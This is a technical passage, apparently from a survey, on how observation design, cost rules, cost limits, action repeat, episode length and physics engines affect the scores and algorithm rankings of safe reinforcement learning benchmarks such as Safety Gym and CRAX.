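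Even the standard sensors include inputs that a task doesn't need. *SPoRt* (2025) uses a Safety-Gymnasium task with 44 inputs and counts seven of them as irrelevant. Because the robot moves on a flat surface, one axis each of the accelerometer and velocimeter and two axes of the gyroscope provide no useful information. The three magnetometer readings provide none either, because the task has no magnetic flux. By the argument about available policies, deleting irrelevant inputs cannot improve the best policy, but it can speed up training. Kim and Ha (2020), in *Observation Space Matters*, built a search procedure that tests the inputs of a control task and removes the unnecessary ones. Agents learned significantly faster with the resulting observations than with hand-designed ones.

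*Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices On Training Reinforcement Learning* (Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2025) describes a more detailed experiment, in which an agent learns to fly one spacecraft around another and inspect 99 points on the other's surface. A point counts as inspected when it is in view and in sunlight. The agent always observes its own position and velocity. Three optional sensors add a count of the points inspected so far, the angle of the Sun, and the direction of the nearest cluster of uninspected points. Hamilton and colleagues trained PPO with all eight combinations of these sensors, using ten seeds for each and the same training settings throughout. The success rate below is the share of episodes in which the agent inspected all the points, and fuel use is the total change in velocity that the thrusters produced.

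| Extra sensors | Total reward | Success rate | Fuel use (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 0.83 | 13.62 |
| Count | 3.26 | 0.04 | 56.29 |
| Sun angle | 7.55 | 0.16 | 8.20 |
| Direction | 8.21 | 0.58 | 9.46 |
| Count and Sun angle | 3.22 | 0.00 | 52.80 |
| Count and direction | 8.70 | 0.28 | 4.78 |
| Sun angle and direction | 9.32 | 0.71 | 3.23 |
| All three | 8.98 | 0.48 | 5.18 |

An agent with all three sensors could ignore the count and fly exactly as well as an agent with only the other two. Yet adding the count lowered the success rate from 0.71 to 0.48 and the reward from 9.32 to 8.98, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap on either measure. Without the other sensors, adding the count lowered the success rate from 0.83 to 0.04. The extra sensor did not remove any available policies, so these drops must come from training.

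The best observation also depends on the metric. Agents with no extra sensors had the highest success rate, but agents with the Sun angle and the direction earned the highest reward and used about a quarter as much fuel.

This experiment is limited as evidence for safe reinforcement learning because it has no separate cost or cost limit and uses only one algorithm. The fixed training settings keep the comparison clean, but they may suit some combinations better than others. The training procedure also raised the fuel penalty once an agent inspected more than 90% of the points, so an agent that learned slowly also trained under a weaker penalty. This feedback may account for some of the very high fuel use of the agents with the count.

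### Coordinates against binned distances

Two observations can also contain the same information but differ in how easy they are to learn from. If a program can compute each from the other, both allow the same policies, so the best possible score is the same and any difference in results comes from training. Hamilton and colleagues tested something close to this by centring the reference frame on the agent instead of the inspected spacecraft. They found no large effect, but recommend keeping the frame consistent.

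There is good reason to expect a larger difference between pseudo-lidar and coordinates, at least for an algorithm that learns to predict its next observation. On the Safety-Gymnasium sensor, a single hazard 2 metres from the robot gives a reading of 0.33 in its bin. While the robot turns on the spot, this reading stays at 0.33 and only the weaker signals in the two neighbouring bins change, until the hazard crosses the edge of the bin and a different pair of neighbours starts to change. A model has to learn where these edges are and what happens at each. In coordinates, a turn of 2 degrees moves the hazard about 7 centimetres sideways, and the same smooth rule applies in every direction.

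Liu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues changed their observations for this reason, but neither paper includes a run with the default observation to show how much the change helped. No published experiment in safe reinforcement learning seems to compare coordinates with pseudo-lidar while holding the algorithm, task, cost limit and training fixed, although a short search could have missed one. The claim that coordinates are easier to predict is well reasoned but apparently untested on these benchmarks.

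Such an experiment would need at least three types of observation. One group of agents would receive the default pseudo-lidar. A second would receive coordinates only for the objects that the lidar registers, which would change the form but keep the information nearly the same. A third would receive the coordinates of every object. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the form, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the extra information. Running both a model-based and a model-free algorithm would show whether coordinates mainly help methods that have to predict.

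### Sensor readings against camera images

The most direct evidence from a safe reinforcement learning benchmark comes from CRAX, in which Tomilin and colleagues trained four algorithms on the same tasks with three different observations, using ten seeds for each algorithm. The vector observation consists of readings from the robot's body, lidar and compass. The egocentric observation is a picture from a camera on the robot, and the allocentric observation is a picture from a camera outside it. One of the algorithms, PPO, ignores cost. The other three, PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS and P3O, try to keep cost within the limit of 25. P3O does this by raising a penalty on cost step by step for as long as the policy exceeds the limit.

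Three of the eight tasks produced usable results: Point Goal, Point Push and Point Circle, in which the robot has to circle a fixed point without leaving a permitted area. On these tasks, every algorithm received less reward with egocentric images than with vectors, and less still with allocentric images. With the allocentric camera, no algorithm learned to push the block in Point Push. Images also made results vary more between seeds and made it harder to stay within the cost limit, especially with the allocentric camera. Tomilin and colleagues present these comparisons in a chart without exact values, so it shows the direction of the differences but not their precise size.

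On the other five tasks, no algorithm learned anything useful from images, although the same tasks are learnable from vectors. Even PPO, which has no cost limit, failed, so the cost limit cannot be the explanation. A paper that reported only image results on these tasks would make every safe algorithm look like a failure.

The experiment can't separate the effect of missing information from that of harder learning, because switching from vectors to images changed several things at once. The agents received a single picture of 64 by 64 pixels at each step. One still picture does not show how fast the robot is moving, whereas the vector includes velocities, so some information was missing. The picture also consists of 12,288 numbers, about 200 times as many as the 62 in the Point robot's vector, and the agent has to learn which patterns of pixels mean "hazard". The image agents also used a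 different neural network, with layers for processing pictures and wider layers after them. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of switching from vectors to images in the usual way.

The low scores with the allocentric camera are some evidence that learning accounts for much of the loss. In Point Circle, this camera is fixed above the arena, so it can show hazards and boundaries that a camera on the robot would miss. If the amount of visible ground decided the result, the allocentric camera should have had an advantage there. The evidence is weak because the two cameras also differ in angle and in how large nearby objects appear.

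### Two changes in one comparison

An observation can also help one algorithm more than another. Coordinates, for example, should help a model-based method more than a model-free one. This causes a problem when a paper changes the observation and introduces a new algorithm at the same time.

Suppose algorithm A is new and algorithm B is an established baseline. The table gives invented returns for each algorithm with each observation, and all four policies stay within the cost limit.

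| | Default observation | Modified observation | Gain from the modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Algorithm B | 14 | 18 | 4 |
| A's lead over B | −4 | 2 | |

The paper introducing A reports a score of 20 with the modified observation and compares it with B's score of 14, taken from an earlier paper that used the default observation. A appears to lead by 6, but in the default environment B leads by 4, so the comparison ranks the two algorithms in the wrong order for the benchmark as released.

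A's apparent lead of 6 points combines the effects of the observation and the algorithm, and it can be split in two ways. Changing the observation raises A's score by 10, from 10 to 20, and A starts 4 points behind B, so the lead is 10 − 4 = 6. Alternatively, the modification raises B's score by 4, and A leads by 2 when both have it, so the lead is 4 + 2 = 6. The observation accounts for 10 points in the first split and 4 in the second, and the algorithm for −4 and 2. There is no single correct split, because the modification raises A's score by 6 points more than B's.

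Statisticians call this a confound, which means that two causes change together and the data are not enough to separate their effects. Running more seeds would not help, because it would reduce the uncertainty about the 20 and the 14 and make the researchers more confident in a comparison that still mixes the two causes. The published scores would also be the same if A had scored 19 with the default observation, in which case A would be the better algorithm in the default environment by 5 points.

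## Which changes to the task also change the score?

Researchers also change the cost, the cost limit, the layout, the timing and the physics. Some of these changes give the same behaviour a different score. If two laboratories counted the unsafe steps in the same recorded episode by different rules, they would publish different costs for identical driving. Other changes keep the counting rule but make the task easier or harder. A new counting rule can also change the difficulty, because an agent trained under it learns to drive differently.

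### How harm is counted

Under Safety Gym's default cost of 0 or 1 per step, a robot that hits a vase while inside a hazard pays no more than one that is only inside the hazard. In the Goal and Push tasks of CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues add up the costs of all hazards instead. They also make the cost of a round hazard grow with depth:

c = w · max(0, 1 − x/r)

Here x is the robot's distance from the hazard's centre, r is the hazard's radius and w is a weight. The cost is w at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge. In the Pathway task, where a walking robot has to place its feet between hazards, the cost uses the square of the depth, which makes the cost of grazing an edge even lower.

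To compare the rules, suppose a robot crosses a hazard at constant speed and needs 20 steps to go through the middle. A straight path that stays at least 80% of the radius away from the centre takes only 12 steps. With all weights at 1, the two crossings cost:

| Rule | Through the middle | Near the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every step inside | 20 | 12 |
| Grows with depth | 10 | 1.6 |
| Grows with depth squared | 6.7 | 0.2 |

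Moving from the middle path to the edge path reduces the cost by 40% under the first rule and by 84% under the second. A cost limit of 25 allows two edge crossings per episode under the first rule and about 16 under the second, so an agent trained under the second rule can earn reward by repeatedly crossing the edges of hazards. No fixed factor converts one cost into the other, because the first rule gives 2 times the cost of the second for the middle path and almost 8 times for the edge path.

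The rule for assigning cost can vary even within one task. On level 3 of CRAX's Goal task, the agent incurs the same cost anywhere inside a cubic hazard, a higher cost closer to the centre of a round one, and a cost for touching solid obstacles.

Some papers add a cost to a task that had none. Huang and colleagues took Car-Racing, a driving game from OpenAI's Gym library, and added a cost of 1 for every step in which a wheel skids. DreamerV3, a world-model algorithm that does not use the cost, had an average return of 775 and a cost of 580. SafeDreamer had a return of 763 and a cost of 0.04. These costs measure skidding, so they are comparable with another paper's Car-Racing costs only if those also measure skidding.

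### The cost limit

Huang and colleagues gave their baselines a cost limit of 2.0 instead of the customary 25, and they point out the difference in their appendix. The baselines include Safe SLAC and LAMBDA, two model-based algorithms that learn from images and originally used 25. SafeDreamer had a limit of 2.0 on the image tasks and 0 on the vector tasks. The vector results therefore compare SafeDreamer at a limit of 0 with baselines that are allowed a cost of 2 per episode.

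Huang and colleagues did not use a cost limit of 0 on the image tasks because a learned cost model makes small errors. Two of SafeDreamer's three variants plan 15 steps ahead, scale the predicted cost up to a whole episode and compare it with the limit. In a 1,000-step episode, ignoring discounting, a plan passes at a limit of 2.0 only if its predicted cost is below 2 × 15/1,000 = 0.03. At a limit of 25, the threshold would be 0.375. At a limit of 0, even a perfectly safe plan would fail if the model predicted a cost of 0.001 for it. When too few plans pass, the planner ranks all plans by predicted cost and ignores reward. Huang and colleagues say this makes the planner too cautious and keeps it from converging.

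A very low limit also changes the problem for Lagrangian methods. After each round of training, a simple version updates the weight λ on the cost as follows:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

where J_c is the measured cost per episode, d is the limit and η is a step size. With d = 25, λ falls again whenever the cost drops below 25, and the agent can go back to pursuing reward. With d = 0, λ can never fall, because J_c is never negative. A few accidents early in training then raise the weight permanently. Huang and colleagues observe that, near a limit of zero, existing Lagrangian methods often either miss the limit or meet it without completing the task.

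The best policy changes too, as the gate example showed. In the CRAX sweep of limits at 15, 25 and 35, PPO-Lagrangian adapted to each limit, but tightening the limit reduced return much more than loosening it increased return. A constant correction per unit of cost therefore cannot make scores at different limits comparable. The sweep covers only one algorithm and no limit near zero, so it cannot show what happens at a limit of 2.0. Huang and colleagues tried lower limits with SafeDreamer on two Goal tasks. Cost came closer to zero, and they note that return also tended to fall on level 1.

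Whether a task tests safety at all can depend on the cost limit. On level 1 of CRAX's Humanoid Height task, a simulated person has to move forward under a low ceiling. PPO, which ignores cost, ends with an average cost of 20.2. Its policy counts as safe at a limit of 25, so an algorithm can meet that limit without taking cost into account. The same policy would be unsafe at a limit of 15.

Sikchi and colleagues chose their baselines' limit in a less usual way. Their planner, safeLOOP, aims for zero cost within the next eight planned steps but has no limit for the whole episode, so they trained it first and used its final cost, which was below 10, as the limit for CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and a third baseline. This gives all the methods a similar target, but readers cannot compare these baseline scores with published scores that use a limit of 25. The 2025 and 2026 papers discussed earlier also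 differ among themselves, using limits of 0, 10 and 25.

### What "safe" means

Two papers can use the same number as a limit and still impose different constraints. The usual constraint applies only to the average cost. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *SAUTE RL*, use a much stronger one, called almost-sure safety. It requires the total to stay within the limit with probability one:

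P(c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T ≤ d) = 1

Their example is a plane, which ought to land safely every time and not just in 99% of attempts.

Yu and colleagues set a target of at most one violation per 2,000 steps, which they specify holds on average. A strict per-step constraint would instead limit the cost of each individual step. With a cost of 0 or 1, it would either forbid every violation or allow all of them.

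The table applies four definitions to three invented policies, with episodes of 1,000 steps.

| Cost per episode | Average at most 25 | At most 25 in every episode | At most 1 per 2,000 steps on average | No unsafe step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0 in 95% of episodes, 300 in 5% | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0 in 99% of episodes, 30 in 1% | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |

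The first policy satisfies almost-sure safety at 25 but has 40 times as many violations as Yu and colleagues allow. The third meets their target but occasionally exceeds 25. Neither definition is always stricter than the other, and an average cost alone cannot show whether a policy is almost surely safe. At a limit of 0 the first two definitions coincide, because costs cannot be negative and their average can be zero only if practically every episode has zero cost. Lowering a limit on average cost to 0 therefore prohibits violations.

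The definition also affects what information a policy needs. Suppose two safe routes cross inside a hazard, and a robot reaches the crossing with most of its budget used if it took one route, but little used if it took the other. The policy then needs the remaining budget as an input, since switching routes could break the limit. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* to argue for giving the policy its remaining budget, and they think this often helps under an average constraint too.

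An algorithm designed for almost-sure safety does not necessarily achieve it. The guarantee for Sauté RL assumes an infinite penalty once the budget runs out, but a practical version has to use a finite one. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues ran Sauté RL with PPO on eight tasks at three levels, and it met the limit on average cost, a weaker requirement, in only 25% of these cases. On level 1 of Point Goal, its cost was 94. When they raised the budget's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, the cost fell to 0.2, but the return also fell, to −0.6. These results may reflect the settings they chose as much as the method.

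CRAX's definition of safety is stricter than its test. Tomilin and colleagues define the constraint as having to hold from every possible starting state, but they call a policy safe if its cost averages below 25 over 128 evaluation episodes. A policy that incurs high costs from a few rare starting states can therefore still pass.

### The layout

Safety Gym randomises its layouts, but Sootla and colleagues also used a custom task called static point goal in their paper on safety states. It has one large hazard in front of the goal, and the robot has to go around it. The picture of the task seems to come from their Sauté RL paper, so they probably used the task there too.

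If the layout is always the same, an agent can learn one route and repeat it without sensing the hazard. Its score then measures how well it learned that route and is little evidence of how well it would avoid hazards in new places. A fixed layout also removes most of the difference between expected and almost-sure safety. If the starting position is fixed too, and neither the policy nor the physics adds randomness, every episode has the same cost, so the average equals the worst case. This setup is suitable for demonstrating how a method handles its budget, but it can't test how the method handles an unlucky layout. Sootla and colleagues gave the task its own name and ran most of their other tests on the standard Safety Gym tasks, so readers can easily distinguish the two kinds of result.

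Changing the number and type of obstacles can also affect scores in ways that are hard to predict. Level 1 of CRAX's Point Goal has 12 hazards that the robot can drive through. Level 2 has eight of these, eight solid obstacles and smaller goals. From level 1 to level 2, PPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 34.3 to 16.7, while that of FOCOPS rose from 37.2 to 73.3, with costs of about 25 at both levels. Tomilin and colleagues don't explain the rise. No single difficulty factor can convert scores between the two layouts, because it would have to be about a half for PPO-Lagrangian and about two for FOCOPS.

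### Action repeat

In many papers, the agent repeats each chosen action for several steps, which shortens the sequence of decisions it has to learn. Sikchi and colleagues used an action repeat of 5 in the Safety Gym tasks for both safeLOOP and its baselines, so the agent makes 200 decisions in a 1,000-step episode.

A wrapper, which is a small program between the agent and the environment, usually carries out the repetition. It receives five costs for each decision and has to combine them into one. Suppose the robot spends 5% of the episode inside hazards, in five visits of ten steps each. Its true cost is 50, twice the customary limit. The reported cost depends on the wrapper:

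| What the wrapper records for each decision | Average reported cost | Result at a limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the five costs | 50 | Unsafe |
| Cost of the last step only | 10 | Safe |
| 1 if any of the five steps was unsafe | 14 | Safe |

The second wrapper gives 10 because each unsafe step has a one-in-five chance of being the last in its group. For the third wrapper, a visit of m steps overlaps (m + 4)/5 groups on average, so a ten-step visit overlaps 2.8 groups and five such visits give 14. An agent trained with the second wrapper and a limit of 25 could spend about 125 steps per episode inside hazards and still appear to satisfy the constraint.

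The same mistake would be easier to notice with reward than with cost, because a lower cost looks like success. If the wrapper dropped four of every five rewards, the return from progress towards the goal would fall to about a fifth, and the researchers would look for a fault.

Neither Sikchi and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues explain in their papers how they total the cost over repeated steps. Their wrappers may well add it up correctly, but until someone checks their code, readers can't tell whether the published costs contain this error.

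Action repeat changes the task even when the wrapper sums the rewards and costs of the repeated steps. The agent cannot correct its course between decisions, which matters near a hazard. A plan with the same number of decisions also covers more steps. SafeLOOP plans eight decisions, which cover 40 steps at a repeat of 5 and only eight without it. At that repeat, a discount factor of 0.99 per decision is about 0.998 per step. The cost rate also depends on the unit, because a total cost of 50 over 1,000 steps is 0.05 per step but 0.25 per decision.

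Huang and colleagues used an action repeat of 4 for SafeDreamer and raised Safe SLAC's from its original 2 to 4, which cut Safe SLAC's decisions per episode from 500 to 250. They explain that a repeat of 4 had helped LAMBDA and SafeDreamer on image tasks. That is a reason to expect it to help Safe SLAC, but they report no run of Safe SLAC at 2, so we don't know whether the change raised or lowered its score. The cost limit also differed from Safe SLAC's original setting.

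### Episode length and early termination

A fixed limit per episode is stricter when episodes are longer. Tomilin and colleagues use a limit of 25 for all CRAX tasks, although episodes range from 200 to 2,000 steps.

| CRAX task | Steps per episode | Average cost allowed per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 200 | 0.125 |
| Lift | 500 | 0.05 |
| Goal, Circle, Height | 1,000 | 0.025 |
| Push, Pathway, Velocity | 2,000 | 0.0125 |

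By this measure, Reach is ten times as lenient as Push, although the two tasks also have different definitions of cost. Likewise, if a paper doubles the episode length of one task and keeps the limit at 25, the agent is allowed to be unsafe only half as often. The return also tends to grow, because the robot has more time to reach goals.

When episodes can end early, a low cost may reflect a short episode rather than safe behavior. In CRAX, an episode ends if a walking robot falls, which means that its torso leaves a permitted range of heights or angles. Suppose a robot is unsafe on 5% of its steps, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step. Over a full 1,000 steps its cost is 50, but if it falls at step 400 its cost is only 20, which is within the limit of 25. In the Pathway task, Tomilin and colleagues counteract this effect by adding a cost for falling. If a designer instead ends the episode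 at the first violation, and the cost is at most 1 per step, no episode can cost more than 1 and a limit of 25 has no effect.

When episodes end early, a policy can also meet a limit per episode but exceed the corresponding limit per step. For training, Tomilin and colleagues divide the limit of 25 by the episode length to get a bound per step, but they judge the finished policy by its total cost per episode. A robot that falls after 200 steps with a cost of 10 is well within the limit of 25, but its average cost per step is 0.05, twice the bound for a 1,000-step task. Training could therefore continue to penalise a policy that counts as safe in the final test. Readers can detect such cases if a paper reports the average length of its episodes.

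### The physics engine

CRAX runs on MJX, a version of the MuJoCo physics simulator for graphics processors, while Safety-Gymnasium uses the ordinary CPU version. The two versions calculate contacts between objects differently. To check how much this matters, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on the Ant Velocity task, in which a four-legged robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. They used the same speed limit (2.62 metres per second), cost limit (25) and training budget (2 million steps) in both suites, with ten seeds, and set CRAX's episodes to 1,000 steps.

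Both versions ended with a return near 3,000 and a cost that fluctuated around 25. But the return levelled off after about 1 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and the cost exceeded the limit by less in CRAX during training. A comparison at 1 million steps would therefore have shown a difference that had almost disappeared by 2 million.

That difference may have come from the two implementations of PPO rather than the physics. They had different network sizes and optimiser settings, and they limited actions differently. CRAX squashes each action smoothly into the allowed range, while OmniSafe, the library that Tomilin and colleagues used for Safety-Gymnasium, lets the policy choose values outside the range, which the simulator then clips. The task penalises large actions, so the return at the start of training was about −175 in Safety-Gymnasium and −10 in CRAX.

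The test also leaves out the tasks where the physics version should matter most. Ant Velocity computes its cost from the robot's speed, so contacts affect the cost only by changing that speed. In a task that assigns a cost for touching an obstacle, the simulator's contact calculation helps determine whether a cost occurs, so the same sequence of actions could have a different cost under another physics version.

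## Do algorithm rankings survive a change of environment?

Algorithm rankings often change between environments, so they are not a reliable substitute for raw scores that cannot be compared. This matters because many readers want to know which method to use and care little about its exact score. A well-documented case in safe reinforcement learning is constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which beat a Lagrangian method in a 2017 paper and lost badly to two of them in a 2019 paper. Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers.

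### CPO in 2017 and 2019

A Lagrangian method adjusts its weight on cost gradually, so the policy can exceed the cost limit in the meantime. CPO computes a new weight from scratch at every update. It uses linear approximations of the return and cost near the current policy, then picks the step with the highest predicted return that keeps the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. If no such step exists, it takes a step chosen only to reduce cost.

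In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) compared CPO on two tasks with primal-dual optimisation (PDO), a Lagrangian method that took the same kind of restricted steps. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but has to stay inside a narrower safe region. In Gather, it collects apples and has to avoid bombs. CPO's cost settled close to the limit in every environment. PDO usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. In Circle with a four-legged robot, for instance, PDO's cost rose sharply around iteration 350, when the robot learned to run.

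Ray and colleagues found the opposite in Safety Gym. On average, CPO's final cost was far above the limit and TRPO-Lagrangian's was close to it. The gap appears with all three robots:

| Robot | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.353 | 0.014 |
| Car | 0.361 | 0.022 |
| Doggo | 1.065 | 0.019 |

These figures are each algorithm's excess over the limit as a fraction of PPO's, so on Doggo, CPO exceeded the limit by more than PPO, which ignores cost. Ray and colleagues say that their result contradicts the 2017 paper. They blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the environments in which CPO had been tested before.

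The papers agree about the Lagrangian methods' final costs, which were good in 2019, just as PDO tended to satisfy the limit by the end of training in 2017. They disagree about CPO's final costs, and also about its costs during training, since its cost rate in Safety Gym was more than twice that of TRPO-Lagrangian.

CPO's theoretical guarantee is too weak to rule out such a result. For an exact version of the update, Achiam and colleagues prove that

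J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where J_c is the discounted cost, d is the limit, δ restricts how far the policy may move and γ is the discount factor. The last quantity, ε, measures how much the new policy's choice of action can change the expected cost in the worst state. With their settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the second term is about 5,600 times ε. An ε of only 0.01 would therefore allow the cost to exceed the limit by 56.

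### Was it the environment?

The two papers differ in much more than their tasks.

| | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Circle, Gather | Goal, Button, Push |
| Steps per episode | 15 to 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost limit | 0.1 to 10 | 25 |
| Cost that CPO constrains | Mostly true cost plus predicted risk | True cost |
| Hidden layers of the policy network | 64 and 32 units | 256 and 256 units |
| Steps of experience per update | 50,000 or 100,000 | 30,000 or 60,000 |
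| Seeds | 5 or 10 | 3 |

The predicted risk could matter most. In all but one of the 2017 environments, Achiam and colleagues increased the cost by a learned estimate of the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. CPO therefore constrained an overestimate of the true cost, which gave it a safety margin, and most published curves show this overestimate. Ray and colleagues left out the predictor. When Achiam and colleagues also left it out in a separate test, CPO still came close to meeting the true limit, so the omission probably explains only part of the reversal. Neither paper reports the direct test, which would be to run CPO with the predictor in Safety Gym.

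Tuning is another possible cause. Ray and colleagues adjusted the settings of each class of algorithm by hand and warn that the results may not show any of them at its best. A misunderstanding of the method is unlikely because Achiam helped invent it, but ordinary differences between implementations can be large. *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page of benchmark results from the OmniSafe library, compares PPO in three libraries. On Ant Velocity, OmniSafe's version earned an average return of 4,296, against 2,607 for Tianshou's and 1,781 for Stable-Baselines3's. On HalfCheetah Velocity, OmniSafe's version came last with 3,507, and the other two earned 6,299 and 5,075.

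The same page has better evidence that the environment matters, because it reports results for CPO and both Lagrangian methods from one library, with a cost limit of 25 and 10 million training steps. The six velocity tasks set a speed limit, and the eight navigation tasks are versions of Goal and Button for the Point and Car robots. The averages below are calculated from the published costs.

| Algorithm | Velocity tasks within the limit | Average cost | Navigation tasks within the limit | Average cost |
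|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6 of 6 | 12.1 | 0 of 8 | 40.1 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 of 6 | 22.8 | 2 of 8 | 28.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 of 6 | 12.8 | 3 of 8 | 32.6 |

CPO has the best record on the velocity tasks and the worst on the navigation tasks. Its lead on the velocity tasks is fragile because TRPO-Lagrangian failed only one of them, with an average cost of 59.6 and a standard deviation of 117.4, so a few very bad runs may have caused the failure. The navigation result is more consistent, with TRPO-Lagrangian's cost below CPO's on seven of the eight tasks. This supports the 2019 ranking for navigation tasks, though the Lagrangian methods also exceeded the cost limit on most of them.

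The choice of tasks can therefore determine how safe CPO looks. Researchers still use CPO as a baseline. *CSPO* (2026) runs it through OmniSafe with ten other existing methods on five locomotion and four navigation tasks, while *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses four of each. If each task had the average cost shown in the table for its type, CPO would average 24.5 on five velocity and four navigation tasks, just within the limit, and 26.1 on four of each, just above it.

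Other recent papers do not agree on a ranking. In *SteinGate* (2026), CPO's cost stays close to or above the limit on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian also remain above it. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that PPO-Lagrangian oscillates and often breaks its constraints. Both papers propose a competing method, so their authors had less reason to tune the baselines thoroughly. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark built from operations research problems, places CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS in its most stable group.

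### One hopping robot in two suites

*Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024), a study of ordinary reinforcement learning, shows that algorithm rankings can differ even between two versions of what looks like the same task. It compares the OpenAI Gym and DeepMind Control Suite versions of Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. Both versions run on the MuJoCo simulator.

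In the Gym version, the robot earns reward for staying upright and moving forward, and the episode ends when it falls. The robot in the Control Suite version has one more controllable joint. It earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and an episode runs for 1,000 steps even if the robot falls immediately. A fallen robot earns nothing in this version, so an agent that has not learned to stand gets little information about what to improve.

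Voelcker and colleagues ran three algorithms on both versions and on a modified Gym version that did not end early, with 30 seeds for the learning curves. SAC is model-free, while MBPO and ALM are model-based. The results were:

| Version | SAC | MBPO and ALM |
|---|---|---|
| Gym | Solved the task | As good as SAC or better |
| Gym without early ending | About the same as before | ALM about the same, MBPO struggled |
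| Control Suite | Struggled | No reward |

A researcher who used only Gym could conclude that the model-based methods were the better choice, while one who used only the Control Suite would conclude that they had failed. Removing the early ending in the middle version hurt MBPO but not ALM, so that change alone cannot explain ALM's failure on the Control Suite, though it might contribute in combination with the sparser reward or the extra joint.

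Voelcker and colleagues kept each algorithm's settings the same throughout, and moderate tuning did not fix the poor performance of MBPO or ALM. They point out that TD-MPC2, another model-based method, performs well on the Control Suite's Hopper. The study therefore does not show that model-based methods in general fail on that task. All the algorithms in the study were first published with results on Gym, which may have favoured the Gym version. Voelcker and colleagues did not run TD-MPC2 on Gym because it might have needed substantial changes to handle episodes that end early.

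They also tested DIAYN, which learns without a task reward by training a policy to produce "skills" that a second network, the discriminator, can tell apart. The original DIAYN paper used a version of Hopper in which episodes could end early, and obtained a variety of moving skills. On the Control Suite, the robot mostly settled into different still poses, which are easy for the discriminator to distinguish. This comparison is based on watching the behaviour, not on a score. But it suggests that the rule for ending an episode, which the DIAYN paper could treat as a benchmark detail, helped to produce the moving skills.

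### Different winners within one benchmark

CRAX shows that rankings can also change between tasks that share a simulator, a codebase and a research team. The table gives the return of three algorithms on level 1 of seven tasks, with the cost in brackets. Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds and a cost limit of 25.

| Task | FOCOPS | PPO-Lagrangian | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Push | 64.3 (24.4) | 26.6 (17.6) | 47.7 (26.7) |
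| Reacher Reach | 149.4 (24.6) | 100.2 (23.9) | 98.6 (24.6) |
| Point Goal | 37.2 (25.1) | 34.3 (24.9) | 33.6 (25.2) |
| Humanoid Height | 2,563.5 (6.4) | 2,792.9 (6.4) | 2,328.8 (6.9) |
| Humanoid Velocity | 228.3 (3.1) | 2,442.8 (12.0) | 1,625.6 (19.3) |
| Walker Pathway | 876.5 (6.2) | 8,974.3 (16.6) | 9,137.1 (16.2) |
| Spider Lift | 0.4 (1.6) | 15.5 (9.6) | 16.6 (12.1) |

FOCOPS earned 2.4 times as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian on Push but only a tenth as much on Pathway. Tomilin and colleagues describe FOCOPS as best in navigation and on the Reach task, and worst at moving forward on legs. They also list Height among its worst tasks, although P3O earned less than FOCOPS on level 1. Changing one training setting put PPO-Lagrangian above FOCOPS on Push, so the table shows how the algorithms rank only under the settings Tomilin and colleagues chose.

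Level 1 of Pathway is a weak test of safety because even PPO met the limit, as it did on Humanoid Height. FOCOPS did badly on Humanoid Height because it hardly learned to walk. A ranking that averages over such tasks partly measures how well each algorithm learns to move.

On Point Goal, the ranking depends on a tiny difference in cost. FOCOPS had the highest return, but its cost of 25.1 counted as unsafe, so PPO-Lagrangian ranked first with a cost of 24.9. In a shorter run with the same settings and three seeds, FOCOPS had a cost of 24.8 and would have counted as safe.

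Which algorithm ranks first overall depends on the measure. Across the eight tasks and three levels, P3O had the highest safe return in eight of the 24 cases, FOCOPS in six and PPO-Lagrangian in two. But PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in 96% of the cases, compared with 83% for FOCOPS and 71% for P3O.

### What about the observation alone?

None of these reversals came from changing only the observation. The 2017 and 2019 tests of CPO differ in robots, tasks, cost limits, networks and safety margin. The two original Hopper versions differ in observation, body, reward and the rule for ending an episode. The CRAX tasks differ in almost everything except the software.

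CRAX's comparison of sensor readings with camera images comes closer, but it also changed the network, and its chart is too imprecise to check close rankings. It is plausible that replacing lidar with coordinates would reverse a ranking, as in the invented two-by-two example, but these studies don't show it. They also can't show how often rankings reverse, since the CPO and Hopper cases attracted attention because the results disagreed.

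### Telling a reversal from chance

A ranking can also appear to change because training runs vary. Tomilin and colleagues trained every CRAX baseline with 20 seeds on all eight level 1 tasks and measured how the 95% confidence interval narrowed as they added seeds. The interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, averaged over tasks, algorithms, and both return and cost. With three seeds, the methods' intervals overlapped for most of training and did not establish their order.

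The number of seeds needed depends on the task. With ten seeds, the margin was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on Push, Lift and Pathway. A narrow interval from a few seeds can also be misleading. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

To check for a reversal, a researcher can calculate algorithm A's lead over algorithm B separately in each environment. With n seeds per algorithm, an approximate 95% interval for the lead is

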